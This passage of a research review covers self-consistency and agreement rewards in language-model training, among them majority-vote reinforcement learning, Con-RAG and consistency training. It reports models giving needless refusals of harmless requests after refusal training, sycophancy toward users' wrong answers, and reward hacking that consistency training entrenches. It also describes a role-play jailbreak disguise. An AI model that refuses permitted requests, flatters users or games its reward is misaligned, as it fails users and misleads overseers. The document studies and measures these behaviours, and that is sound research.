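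In one comparison, CoVo scored 51.2% on MATH-500 with a Llama model, close to the 51.8% from training with correct labels. But its consistency score does not rule out the "0" strategy. If every sample answers "0", there is no other answer for a reasoning step to support, so every solution gets a perfect score. The method may make that state harder to reach, and the variety bonus discourages it, but nothing in the consistency score would move the model out of it.

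### Losing the right answer

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' accuracy on each problem during training. The models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems before training. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, and lost accuracy on 21.6%.

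The damage was concentrated in the weakest model, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues describe such problems as going from correct to incorrect, but many of the losses must have been partial. The Llama model's overall accuracy after training was 52.1%, and answering all the other problems correctly would have given it only 46.2%.

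The term "correct-answer extinction window" refers to the early period when the right answer can still win the vote. On problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the right answer won nearly 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Once a wrong answer had become the majority, the model rarely recovered.

A developer can look for the end of this window without knowing the correct answers. Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete for the majority and falls when one takes over, before accuracy visibly drops. Their modified method reduces rewards while votes are unstable, gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where one answer seems to have taken over. This raised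 average accuracy across four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. A falling flip rate is still ambiguous, since the vote may have settled on the right answer.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may be too small to show which answer the model gives most often, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. Extra samples fix only the first problem. When the most common answer is wrong, extra samples make that answer more likely to win the vote.

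Wang and colleagues saw the second problem when they trained a small Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost none of the pseudo-labels were correct at any point in training. The average vote share still rose towards 1, while accuracy fell from under 1% to zero. Someone who looked only at the vote share would have thought training was going well.

Wang and colleagues also tested plain majority-vote training on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, scoring the final model instead of the best checkpoint. In seven cases the model collapsed or finished below its starting accuracy. Five of those were on multiple-choice benchmarks, perhaps because wrong answers coincide more often when there are only a few options. Their method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, which helps with unlucky samples but can't detect a popular wrong answer. Detecting one takes information from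 outside the vote, such as the external tool that *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to check solutions.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues offer a reason why training on votes often works despite the wrong labels. The sharpening account describes training on one question at a time, but a training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to the weights they share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

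Unrelated errors mostly cancel. If 256 errors of equal size point in random directions, their sum is only about 16 times as large as one of them, because the sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number. It would be 256 times as large if they all pointed the same way. The useful part of the update is similar from question to question, so it grows faster than these unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

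To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same solutions, then measured the cosine of the angle between each update and the one from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The table gives their estimates for one small Qwen model. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

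| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with correct-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, some rewards flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, more rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule took the reward away from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. Systematic errors largely destroyed the direction, while the same number of random errors left it intact. Majority votes behaved like random errors on all five models the researchers examined.

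This also explains how a model can learn to solve problems on which its majority vote was wrong. Before training, the main model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were used for training. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 problems, and it had become wrong on 3 of the 68 where it was right before training.

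The runs were fairly short, at 26 steps of 256 questions each, or about 6,700 questions. The DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues reached its peak after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions, although it had made many more updates by then. So the finding may explain the rise in accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the fall. Even within 20 steps, training on correct labels raised the accuracy of the majority vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

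Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when the model sees the same questions so often that its errors build up. The collapse on the 30 AIME problems fits the second prediction. The results of He and colleagues on small training sets fit it only partly, because the model became fixed on its wrong answers to the repeated questions but improved on other questions.

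### Why hedges earn nothing here

In documented failures of majority-vote training on these problems, the model becomes certain too early, often of a wrong answer. In Wilson and colleagues' vote-trained run, the gap between how often an answer matched the majority and how often it was correct grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. In their run with correct labels, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. But some of the growing certainty comes from reinforcement learning in general. The average vote share in the correct-label run rose from 0.38 to 0.55, while the majority answer was right about as often as before.

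Hedging isn't among these failures, partly because of how programs extract answers. Wilson and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box. A solution without a readable boxed answer had no vote and received a reward of 0. Shafayat and colleagues also left such solutions out of the vote. Suppose three of eight samples answer "1932", two answer "1931", and three say the date is uncertain and give no year. "1932" wins, and GRPO gives each sample with that answer an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five −0.77. Training therefore discourages expressing doubt exactly as much as answering "1931", even though the samples are split and some doubt is justified.

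Adding a hedge to an answer has no direct effect on the reward, because the program still extracts the answer. These studies mainly track accuracy, vote share and entropy, so they could have missed a change in how often the model hedged its answers.

The protection also depends on how the program treats non-answers. The short example program in Zuo and colleagues' paper counts whatever the extractor returns for each solution. If an extractor returned the same blank value for every solution without an answer, those blanks would count as matching votes and could win. A model could also write "cannot be determined" inside the box, which many programs would accept as an answer. Developers can check for both problems by reading the pseudo-labels.

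Going by Wilson and colleagues' argument, a larger batch would probably not help if such a reply did start to win majority votes. A wrong number is usually specific to one problem, so these errors tend to cancel across a batch. But "Cannot be determined" fits every problem, so rewarding it would push the model in the same direction each time, much as the length rule did.

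## Training for agreement on open-ended questions

A question such as "Why did the bridge close?" has no short answer to extract and count, so an agreement reward must compare whole texts. A noncommittal reply still gets a score, whereas on math problems it usually got no reward. If agreement rewards make models vague, the effect should appear on open-ended questions.

Few researchers have trained models to agree with themselves on open-ended questions, and the three closest studies all took precautions against empty answers. These precautions were sensible, but they make it hard to tell what a reward for agreement would have done by itself.

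### Rewarding similar answers to reworded questions

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to a question and the model writes its answer with those passages in the prompt. Rewording a question can change the answer, partly because the new wording can bring up different passages. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (Hamman, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service assistant that gives one set of instructions when asked how to close a savings account and another when asked how to shut it down.

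Their method, Con-RAG, trains the model with GRPO. A second model rewords each question in $n$ ways, the search program fetches five passages for each wording, and the model being trained writes $g$ answers to each. The reward for answer $j$ to wording $i$, written $o_{ij}$, is its average similarity to the answers given to all the other wordings:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

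With six wordings of a question and four answers to each, every answer can be compared with 20 answers to the other wordings. To save computing time, Hamman and colleagues compared each answer with only three of these, each from a different wording. GRPO groups answers by wording, so training makes an answer more likely if it resembles the answers to other wordings more closely than the other three answers in its group do.

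They measured similarity with BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation. For long answers, they counted single words and pairs of adjacent words. Let $p_1$ be the share of an answer's words that also occur in the other answer, and $p_2$ the same share for pairs. If the answer has $c$ words and the other has $r$, then

$$\text{sim} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big)\,\sqrt{p_1\, p_2}$$

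The first factor penalises an answer that is shorter than the other one.

### What word overlap rewards

If every answer has the form "Engineers closed it because of rust" but names a different cause, any two answers share five of their six words and four of their five adjacent word pairs, which gives a similarity of 0.82. Replacing "rust" with the vaguer "damage" does not raise the score, because BLEU does not count "damage" as a match for "rust". Leaving out the cause, as in "Engineers closed it", lowers the score to 0.37 because of the length penalty. BLEU therefore rewards hedges much less than the no-contradiction test, which gave "the late 1860s" full marks.

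Padding does raise the similarity, though, to 0.94 if every answer opens with "The reasons can be complicated, but in this particular case", although the answers still disagree about the cause. A padded answer scores only 0.29 against the plain ones, and padded answers score higher than plain ones only once about 40% of all answers are padded. A model trained with this reward seems more likely to pick up stock phrases than to give decades instead of years.

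### Results without correct answers

Hamman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of questions, ELI5 and Natural Questions, with agreement as the only reward. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was factually correct and whether pairs of answers to different wordings of the same question gave the same core information. Information consistency in the table is the share of pairs that did. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the model on reference answers.

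| Questions | Model | Word overlap | Information consistency | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Original | 8.6 | 62.8% | 74% |
| ELI5 | Con-RAG | 14.6 | 72.7% | 78% |
| ELI5 | Fine-tuned on references | 15.3 | 40.8% | 51% |
| Natural Questions | Original | 14.2 | 53.2% | 61% |
| Natural Questions | Con-RAG | 22.8 | 59.3% | 59% |
| Natural Questions | Fine-tuned on references | 37.1 | 36.2% | 22% |

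Con-RAG made the answers more consistent on both sets without much change in accuracy. Hamman and colleagues suggest that agreement filters out errors, since a made-up detail is unlikely to recur across different wordings and passages. Wang and colleagues had the same idea about reasoning.

The changes in accuracy are too small to support strong conclusions, and the paper reports no error bars. Most of its accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 questions. If so, the gain on ELI5 is four questions and the loss on Natural Questions is two, and either could be due to chance.

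A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, appears to have gained far more on ELI5, where its judged accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Two other results in the paper cast doubt on that gain. In one, sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.5, without any training, raised its judged accuracy to 52%.

The other result comes from a run in which exact match replaced BLEU as the reward. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so the reward should have been zero nearly every time and the model should have learned almost nothing. All three of the paper's measures of word overlap matched the original model's to one decimal place. Yet the judge, here GPT-4o, rated 49% of the answers correct, 11 points more than before training. Ratings that change this much when the text seems to have hardly changed cannot settle a question about differences of two or four points, although a different judge scored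 the Llama answers.

A more basic problem is that higher consistency with steady accuracy could mean the model became either more reliable or more generic, so these figures can't rule out vagueness. If two replies both say that "several factors can cause this", the consistency judge should pass them because they contain the same core information. The accuracy judge may pass them too, because the statement is true.

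The paper uses ROUGE to measure how much answers overlap with the reference answers, and a generic answer should score poorly. The score rose from 21.9 to 24.2 on ELI5 and fell from 26.9 to 23.5 on Natural Questions. ROUGE also depends heavily on style. Fine-tuning on the reference answers raised the score to 23.5 on ELI5, while judged accuracy fell by 23 points.

If Con-RAG does make answers vaguer, the effect should be largest where different wordings of a question retrieve different passages. A model can give consistent answers across two sets of passages by leaving out every detail that only one set contains, which sometimes removes an error and sometimes removes the answer. On the 31% of Natural Questions where the passages overlapped least, Con-RAG raised information consistency from 41.5% to 55.2%. Where they overlapped most, it rose only from 64.9% to 67.5%. Hamman and colleagues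 do not break down accuracy in the same way, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, the model lost on the low-overlap questions.

### Con-RAG's tests for generic answers

Hamman and colleagues used several tests to look for generic answers. In one, they trained the model on one set of questions and tested it on another. They reasoned that a model that had settled on a few safe answers for its training set would repeat them on the new set, where they would be wrong. Accuracy would then fall sharply while consistency stayed high.

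The model trained on Natural Questions scored 74% on ELI5, the same as the original model, and its information consistency rose from 62.8% to 69.5%. The model trained on ELI5 scored 57% on Natural Questions, four points below the original, and its consistency rose from 53.2% to 56.8%. These results are good evidence that the models did not learn stock answers that suit only one dataset. We can't conclude much from them about vague answers such as "it depends on several factors", which fit questions in both datasets equally well.

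They also checked whether the gains came merely from shared phrasing by replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare words by meaning, and training the model on Natural Questions again. Word overlap between answers fell from 22.8 to 18.5, while information consistency (60.1%) and accuracy (60%) were about the same as with BLEU. So the model does not need stock phrases to become more consistent, which makes padding a less likely explanation for the results. But a reward based on meaning could also give more credit to an answer that states vaguely what other answers state precisely, and they did not measure this.

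Third, they looked for what they call a collapse signature, in which word overlap rises while information consistency and accuracy fall. The model they fine-tuned on reference answers shows this clearly in the table. On Natural Questions, its answers shared far more words with one another than the original model's did, but the judge found that fewer of them agreed and only 22% were correct. Con-RAG's answers shared both more words and more information than the original model's.

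The signature would detect a model that has learned to word its answers similarly while contradicting itself. It would probably miss a model that has become evasive, because evasive answers agree in both wording and content. Word overlap and information consistency would both rise, and accuracy would fall only if the judge marked evasive answers as wrong.

Hamman and colleagues also advise developers to watch for shorter answers and for a drop in the share of distinct word sequences. These measures come closer to testing for generic answers, since stock phrases would lower the share of distinct sequences. The paper's tables include neither measure for any model, and nobody counted hedges or scored the answers for specificity.

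### The missing run without a penalty

All the long-form Con-RAG runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Hamman and colleagues added it because a model could otherwise maximise the reward with answers that agree but are trivial or wrong. They state that a small penalty prevents this, and their evidence is that the models trained with it did not collapse. They say the agreement reward keeps rising as the penalty gets smaller, but they give no figures for other weights. They also report no long-form run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether it prevented generic answers or whether the reward would never have produced them.

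The closest experiment to the missing run used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers rewarded Qwen 2.5 3B for agreement alone, apparently without a penalty, and the model did not collapse. The share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 42% to 51.5%, while the share that contained the correct answer hardly changed, from 58% to 59%. The model seems to have learned mainly to leave out extra words, which is roughly the opposite of hedging. But its answers were limited to 16 tokens during training, so we can't tell from this run what would happen with paragraph-length answers.

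Majority-vote training collapsed on math problems, which is some reason to expect trouble without a penalty. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature changes only how fast the collapse happens. If that also holds for free text, the varied answers that Con-RAG samples during training would not prevent it.

A weight of 0.05 is not very restrictive either. Under the formula for the best possible model with a KL penalty, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread, which is always less than 1 here, so the penalty is weaker still. This estimate is rough, because an agreement reward changes as the model does, but it suggests that the model may have stayed close to its original behaviour partly because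 training lasted only four passes through the data and used a low learning rate.

The length limit also restricts what these results can show. During training, long-form answers could be at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and ELI5 questions often need several sentences of explanation. Such a short answer has little room for caveats or for the details that separate a specific explanation from a generic one. The amount of both could be different in an application without the limit.

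### An entropy reward for job and investment advice

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, designed the reward itself to discourage uninformative answers. They wanted a model to give equally informative advice to men and women who ask the same question, such as where to study for a master's degree in AI. They took questions about jobs and investments from online forums, wrote a male and a female version of each, and trained Llama 3.2 1B with GRPO.

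The reward has two parts. The first, which they call helpfulness, is the entropy of the answer's text:

$$H(r) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of the symbols in answer $r$ that are symbol $v$. They rescale $H$ to lie between 0 and 1 and call the result $H_{\text{norm}}$. The second part, stability, is highest when the answers to the two versions have the same entropy. For $K$ questions with versions $a$ and $b$,

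$$F_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big|H(r_k^{(a)}) - H(r_k^{(b)})\big|}{\text{MAX\_GAP}}$$

where MAX_GAP is the largest difference in entropy. The total reward is $\alpha H_{\text{norm}} + \beta F_{\text{norm}}$, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty, which the method also includes.)

Two empty answers would satisfy a reward for stability alone, so adding a separate reward for information makes sense. The second reward should prevent empty answers, provided that it measures information. Unlike semantic entropy, this entropy measures only how varied the symbols are within one answer, regardless of what the answer means.

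"Study nursing at Leeds next year" is specific advice, while "Consider options that suit you best" would fit almost anyone. Each has six different words, so if the symbols are words, both have an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. If the symbols are characters, the entropies are 3.72 and 3.70 bits. Shuffling the letters of either sentence into nonsense would leave its character entropy unchanged.

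The measure penalises answers that repeat the same few words and may discourage very short ones. The confidence rewards that He and colleagues studied produced both failures. But a fluent, evasive paragraph has about the same entropy as a fluent, useful one.

The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Average entropy was near 4.5 before and after training:

| Questions | Version | Before | After |
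|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Male | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Jobs | Female | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| Investments | Male | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Investments | Female | 4.56 | 4.48 |

If the symbols are characters, 4.5 bits is about normal for ordinary English with some numbers and punctuation. The steady figures therefore do not show that the advice remained informative, since the averages might look much the same if the model had replaced every named employer with "companies in your field".

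The gap between the male and female versions shrank, but it was not clearly there to begin with, since neither of the gaps before training was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Prabhune and colleagues also tested 51 questions individually. The gap was significant for three before training and two afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

Answers with equal entropy can also give different advice. A model could get a perfect stability score even if it recommended that men buy shares and women keep their savings in cash, as long as the two answers had equally varied text. So the study did not strictly reward agreement, and its result is not evidence for or against the claim that agreement makes models vague. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss qualities that users care about, and suggest measuring semantic similarity and factual overlap in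 future work. They expect the KL penalty to prevent overly generic answers, but they did not test the model without it.

### Moral arguments that a model judges for itself

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured evasive advice directly in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a study of moral dilemmas. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each dilemma, the prompt assigned an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, and the model wrote eight arguments. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of arguments, once in each order, on logic, persuasiveness and how well they helped resolve the issue. Arguments that won more comparisons got higher rewards.

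The reward therefore depended on how good the model judged an argument to be, and did not compare the model's verdicts with one another. The researchers measured consistency only afterwards, on other questions, to see whether better arguments would lead to better judgment.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
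| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and the next two from 1,391 posts by people asking for advice. The model became both more consistent and much more direct. If greater consistency always required more evasion, the values in the first two rows would have moved in opposite directions.

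The figures for indirect advice overstate the change because each version of the model scored its own replies. When a larger Gemma model that took no part in the training scored the same replies, indirect advice fell from 11.2% to 0.6%, a drop of 10.6 points instead of 19.3. Acceptance of the user's framing still rose under the larger model's scoring, from 54.3% to 58.6%, though both rates were far higher than the self-scored ones. The two sets of scores often differed on individual replies, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

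The trained model used "can", "may" and "might" more often, but it also used "must" and "should" much more often. A developer who counted only the hedging words might have wrongly concluded that the model had begun to hedge.

The model was direct without ignoring hard cases, describing 19.1% of the ambiguous scenarios as ambiguous, up from 16.0%. But its judgment did not improve. It sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (45.3% and 44.0%), even when the researchers presented the same conflict from the other person's side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premises, which are usually the user's. If someone asks how to make a selfish sister apologise, the quickest way to give a firm answer is to accept that she is selfish. They have not tested this explanation, and they ran each version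 of the training only once.

The model also became more consistent only when giving verdicts. When the researchers asked the trained model to compare pairs of arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%. A developer who checked only one of these tasks could have concluded that training made the model more consistent or less consistent, depending on the task.

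For the worry about hedging, the main limitation is that the training gave the model little opportunity to benefit from a noncommittal answer. Each prompt asked for a clear recommendation. The researchers also removed dilemmas that allowed a compromise, because they expected the model to exploit them. They had a larger model translate each dilemma into logic, with a premise $P$ and two duties $D_1$ and $D_2$, and used a program called a solver to check that

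- $P$ and $D_1$ can both hold,
- $P$ and $D_2$ can both hold, and
- $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all hold.

Of 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 passed the check. A second training run replaced these with invented dilemmas that had passed the same check. No run included dilemmas that allowed a compromise, so the study can't show how much the check mattered.

The study weakens the concern that rewarding self-consistency makes models evasive, because it shows that training can make a model both more consistent and less evasive, but it does not refute the concern. An agreement reward would give "both sides have a point" the maximum score if the model said it every time, and most questions on which people seek advice do allow a compromise.

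One of the study's comparisons suggests that consistency could come from declining to choose. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it. With randomly chosen examples, its verdict depended on the order of the options in 4.3% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%, and it described 30.3% of them as ambiguous, up from 16.0%. It also called 103 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 before. "Irresolvable" is the same verdict whichever option comes first, so some of the added consistency may have come from answers like these. The model called only 32 of the clear-cut scenarios irresolvable with carefully chosen examples, and 3 after training without examples.

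## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in the prompt

A model's answer can depend on parts of the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as a user's guess at the answer or a fictional setting around a dangerous request. Developers can train the model to answer as it would without them. This is a kind of agreement training, since the model's own answer to one prompt becomes the standard for another. But the standard usually comes from the model as it was before training and stays fixed, which strongly affects whether training rewards vague answers.

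### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt $x$ asks a question, and the wrapped prompt $\tilde{x}$ asks the same question with a cue added. The original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes that answer, $y$, more probable after the wrapped prompt by minimising

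$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a user who says they like answer A and then asks whether 2 + 2 is (A) 5 or (B) 4. Without the remark, the original model answers B, so the model is trained to answer B when the remark is included. Nobody checks that B is correct, and if the original model had answered A without the remark, training would have taught it A.

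The same method applies to disguised harmful requests. In one such prompt, the user tells the model to play a boastful expert who never turns down a challenge, then asks how to make an ingredient for an illegal drug. The clean prompt is the request alone. If the original model refuses the clean prompt, training on the pair makes that refusal more likely in response to the disguised version.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which doesn't use answers. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Training reduces the squared distance between the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the clean one, over the shared tokens at the end of both prompts. In the arithmetic example, those tokens are the question and its two options. Before training, they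 tested the idea by pasting the clean activations into a small Gemma model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

### Why a vague answer gains nothing

Suppose the original model answers a question about a bridge with "1932" 60% of the time, "1931" 30% of the time and "it is hard to say" 10% of the time. The average loss in bias-augmented training is lowest, at about 0.90, when the trained model gives these answers at the same rates with the cue in the prompt. A model that hedged 98% of the time and gave each year 1% of the time would have a loss of about 4.15, although a reward for agreement alone would score it close to the maximum. Training the model to copy its original answers therefore preserves their specificity, along with any hedges and mistakes.

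This reasoning covers only the prompts in the training set. The effect on other prompts depends on what the copied answers have in common. Factual questions have different answers, so no single reply fits them all, but "I can't help with that" fits every harmful request. A model can learn to copy this refusal by recognising disguised harm or just by refusing more often. If the training set contains no harmless requests, the loss is the same for both.

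### Results on users' wrong opinions

Irpan and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They measured how often a model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how often it was right when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Measure | Original | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Avoids the user's wrong answer | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
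| Gemma 3 27B | Correct without a cue | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct without a cue | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the models did not become evasive on ordinary questions. They could still have become evasive when a user expressed an opinion, because a model that declines to answer also avoids repeating the user's answer.

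*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this point. The model being trained writes its own reply to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, scores each token of that reply. Averaged over three models, the share of replies that adopted the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for bias-augmented training. Accuracy on the prompts with a wrong opinion rose, which would not have happened if the models had merely started to evade the questions.

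These tests used only wrong suggestions. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) also tested correct ones, using two small models and four training methods. On questions that a model got wrong without help, training reduced the weight it gave to the user's suggestion about as much when the suggestion was correct as when it was wrong.

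### Refusals spread to harmless requests

For disguised harmful requests, Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the original model refused the clean prompt but complied with the disguised one. That left 830 to 1,330 examples per model, and the answer to copy was always a refusal. They then tested the models on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. One of these harmless requests might ask how to kill an unresponsive computer program.

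| Model | Test | Original | Bias-augmented | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Complies with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
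| Gemma 3 27B | Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Complies with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 55.5% | 18.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |

Bias-augmented training made Gemini much safer, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. This is clear evidence of evasion, because the original model answered nearly all of them. The drop in answers on XSTest is less certain, since it amounts to ten requests out of 86 and the confidence intervals overlap. The four Gemma models' answer rates fell less, by at most 3.5 points on XSTest and 7.7 on WildJailbreak.

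Agreement with the model's own answers does not seem to be the main cause of needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on refusals that an older model had written, which involves no such agreement. Gemini then answered 87.5% of the WildJailbreak requests. Gemma 3 27B answered 69.9%, far fewer than after bias-augmented training. So training only on refusals can cause needless refusals, whichever model wrote the training examples.

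The researchers did not try to prevent this loss of helpfulness. Some of their other settings for Gemini reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less, and they expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. The losses are probably smaller on everyday questions, because these tests deliberately use requests that resemble harmful ones.

The figures for activation training look better, but they measure only whether a model refused. Given the boastful-expert prompt, the Gemini model with bias-augmented training refused outright. The model with activation training stayed in character and warned about the dangers without giving instructions, and Irpan and colleagues found that it evaded this way more often. Evading a harmful request is fine, but if the model also evaded harmless ones, these figures might not show it.

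Training a model to copy refusals can do far more damage. When Han and colleagues applied bias-augmented training to gpt-oss-20b on disguised versions of 100 harmful requests, the model refused significantly more harmless requests, and its accuracy fell to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. Their own method, using the same harmful requests, preserved much more of the model's ability, so the training method matters as well as the choice of examples.

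### Models with deliberate flaws

All these experiments started with models that usually behaved well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* examines what happens when they don't. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to create 108 versions with one of four flaws:

- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects;
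- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews;
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic.

They then applied seven consistency methods, including bias-augmented training and activation training. The other five fine-tuned the flawed model on new answers it produced. For example, one sampled three answers and kept the one the model gave the highest average probability per token, while another kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in a different format.

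| Flaw | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Mean change, bias-augmented (points) | Mean change, activation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The rise in sycophancy doesn't necessarily contradict Irpan and colleagues, because the starting models were different. The models that became more sycophantic were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied were often sycophantic too. The five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average when applied to an ordinary Llama base model, but changed it by only −0.2 points when applied to the version its developers had trained to follow instructions. By the same logic, a model that hedges on the clean prompt should learn to hedge on the wrapped one.

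The large reductions in the last two columns may partly reflect damage to the models. Models averaged 26% on MMLU after bias-augmented training and 28% after activation training, compared with 52% or 53% after the other methods. Guessing gives 25%. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may be worse at finding loopholes. Model size also mattered, as reward hacking increased in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

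Refusals were too rare to account for most of the average 4.3-point drop in emergent misalignment in those runs. The judge gave refusals a perfect score, so evasion could have made misalignment look less common, but only about 1.2% of half a million scored replies were refusals.

### When selection favours evasive replies

Africa and Mani also worked out when choosing among samples makes a behaviour more common. The method draws $k$ independent replies, scores each one, and keeps the reply with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a reply with score $s$ shows the behaviour. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, selection makes the behaviour more common or leaves it unchanged, and a larger $k$ never weakens the effect. If $\eta(s)$ never rises as $s$ rises, selection makes the behaviour rarer or leaves it unchanged.

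They did not test evasion, so applying this condition to it is an inference. Take the model that replies "the late 1860s" with probability 0.30 and otherwise names a year. Under the no-contradiction test, the vague reply has the highest expected score. If the method keeps the best of three samples, it keeps the vague reply whenever at least one sample contains it:

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

The vague reply would supply 66% of the training answers. The share is the same under the same-meaning test, where the vague reply leads only narrowly, because the highest-scoring reply is selected however small its lead. If only four-digit years score, the vague reply is selected only when all three samples are the vague reply, which happens 2.7% of the time. In practice, a program would have to estimate these scores from a few samples, so noise would often hide small leads.

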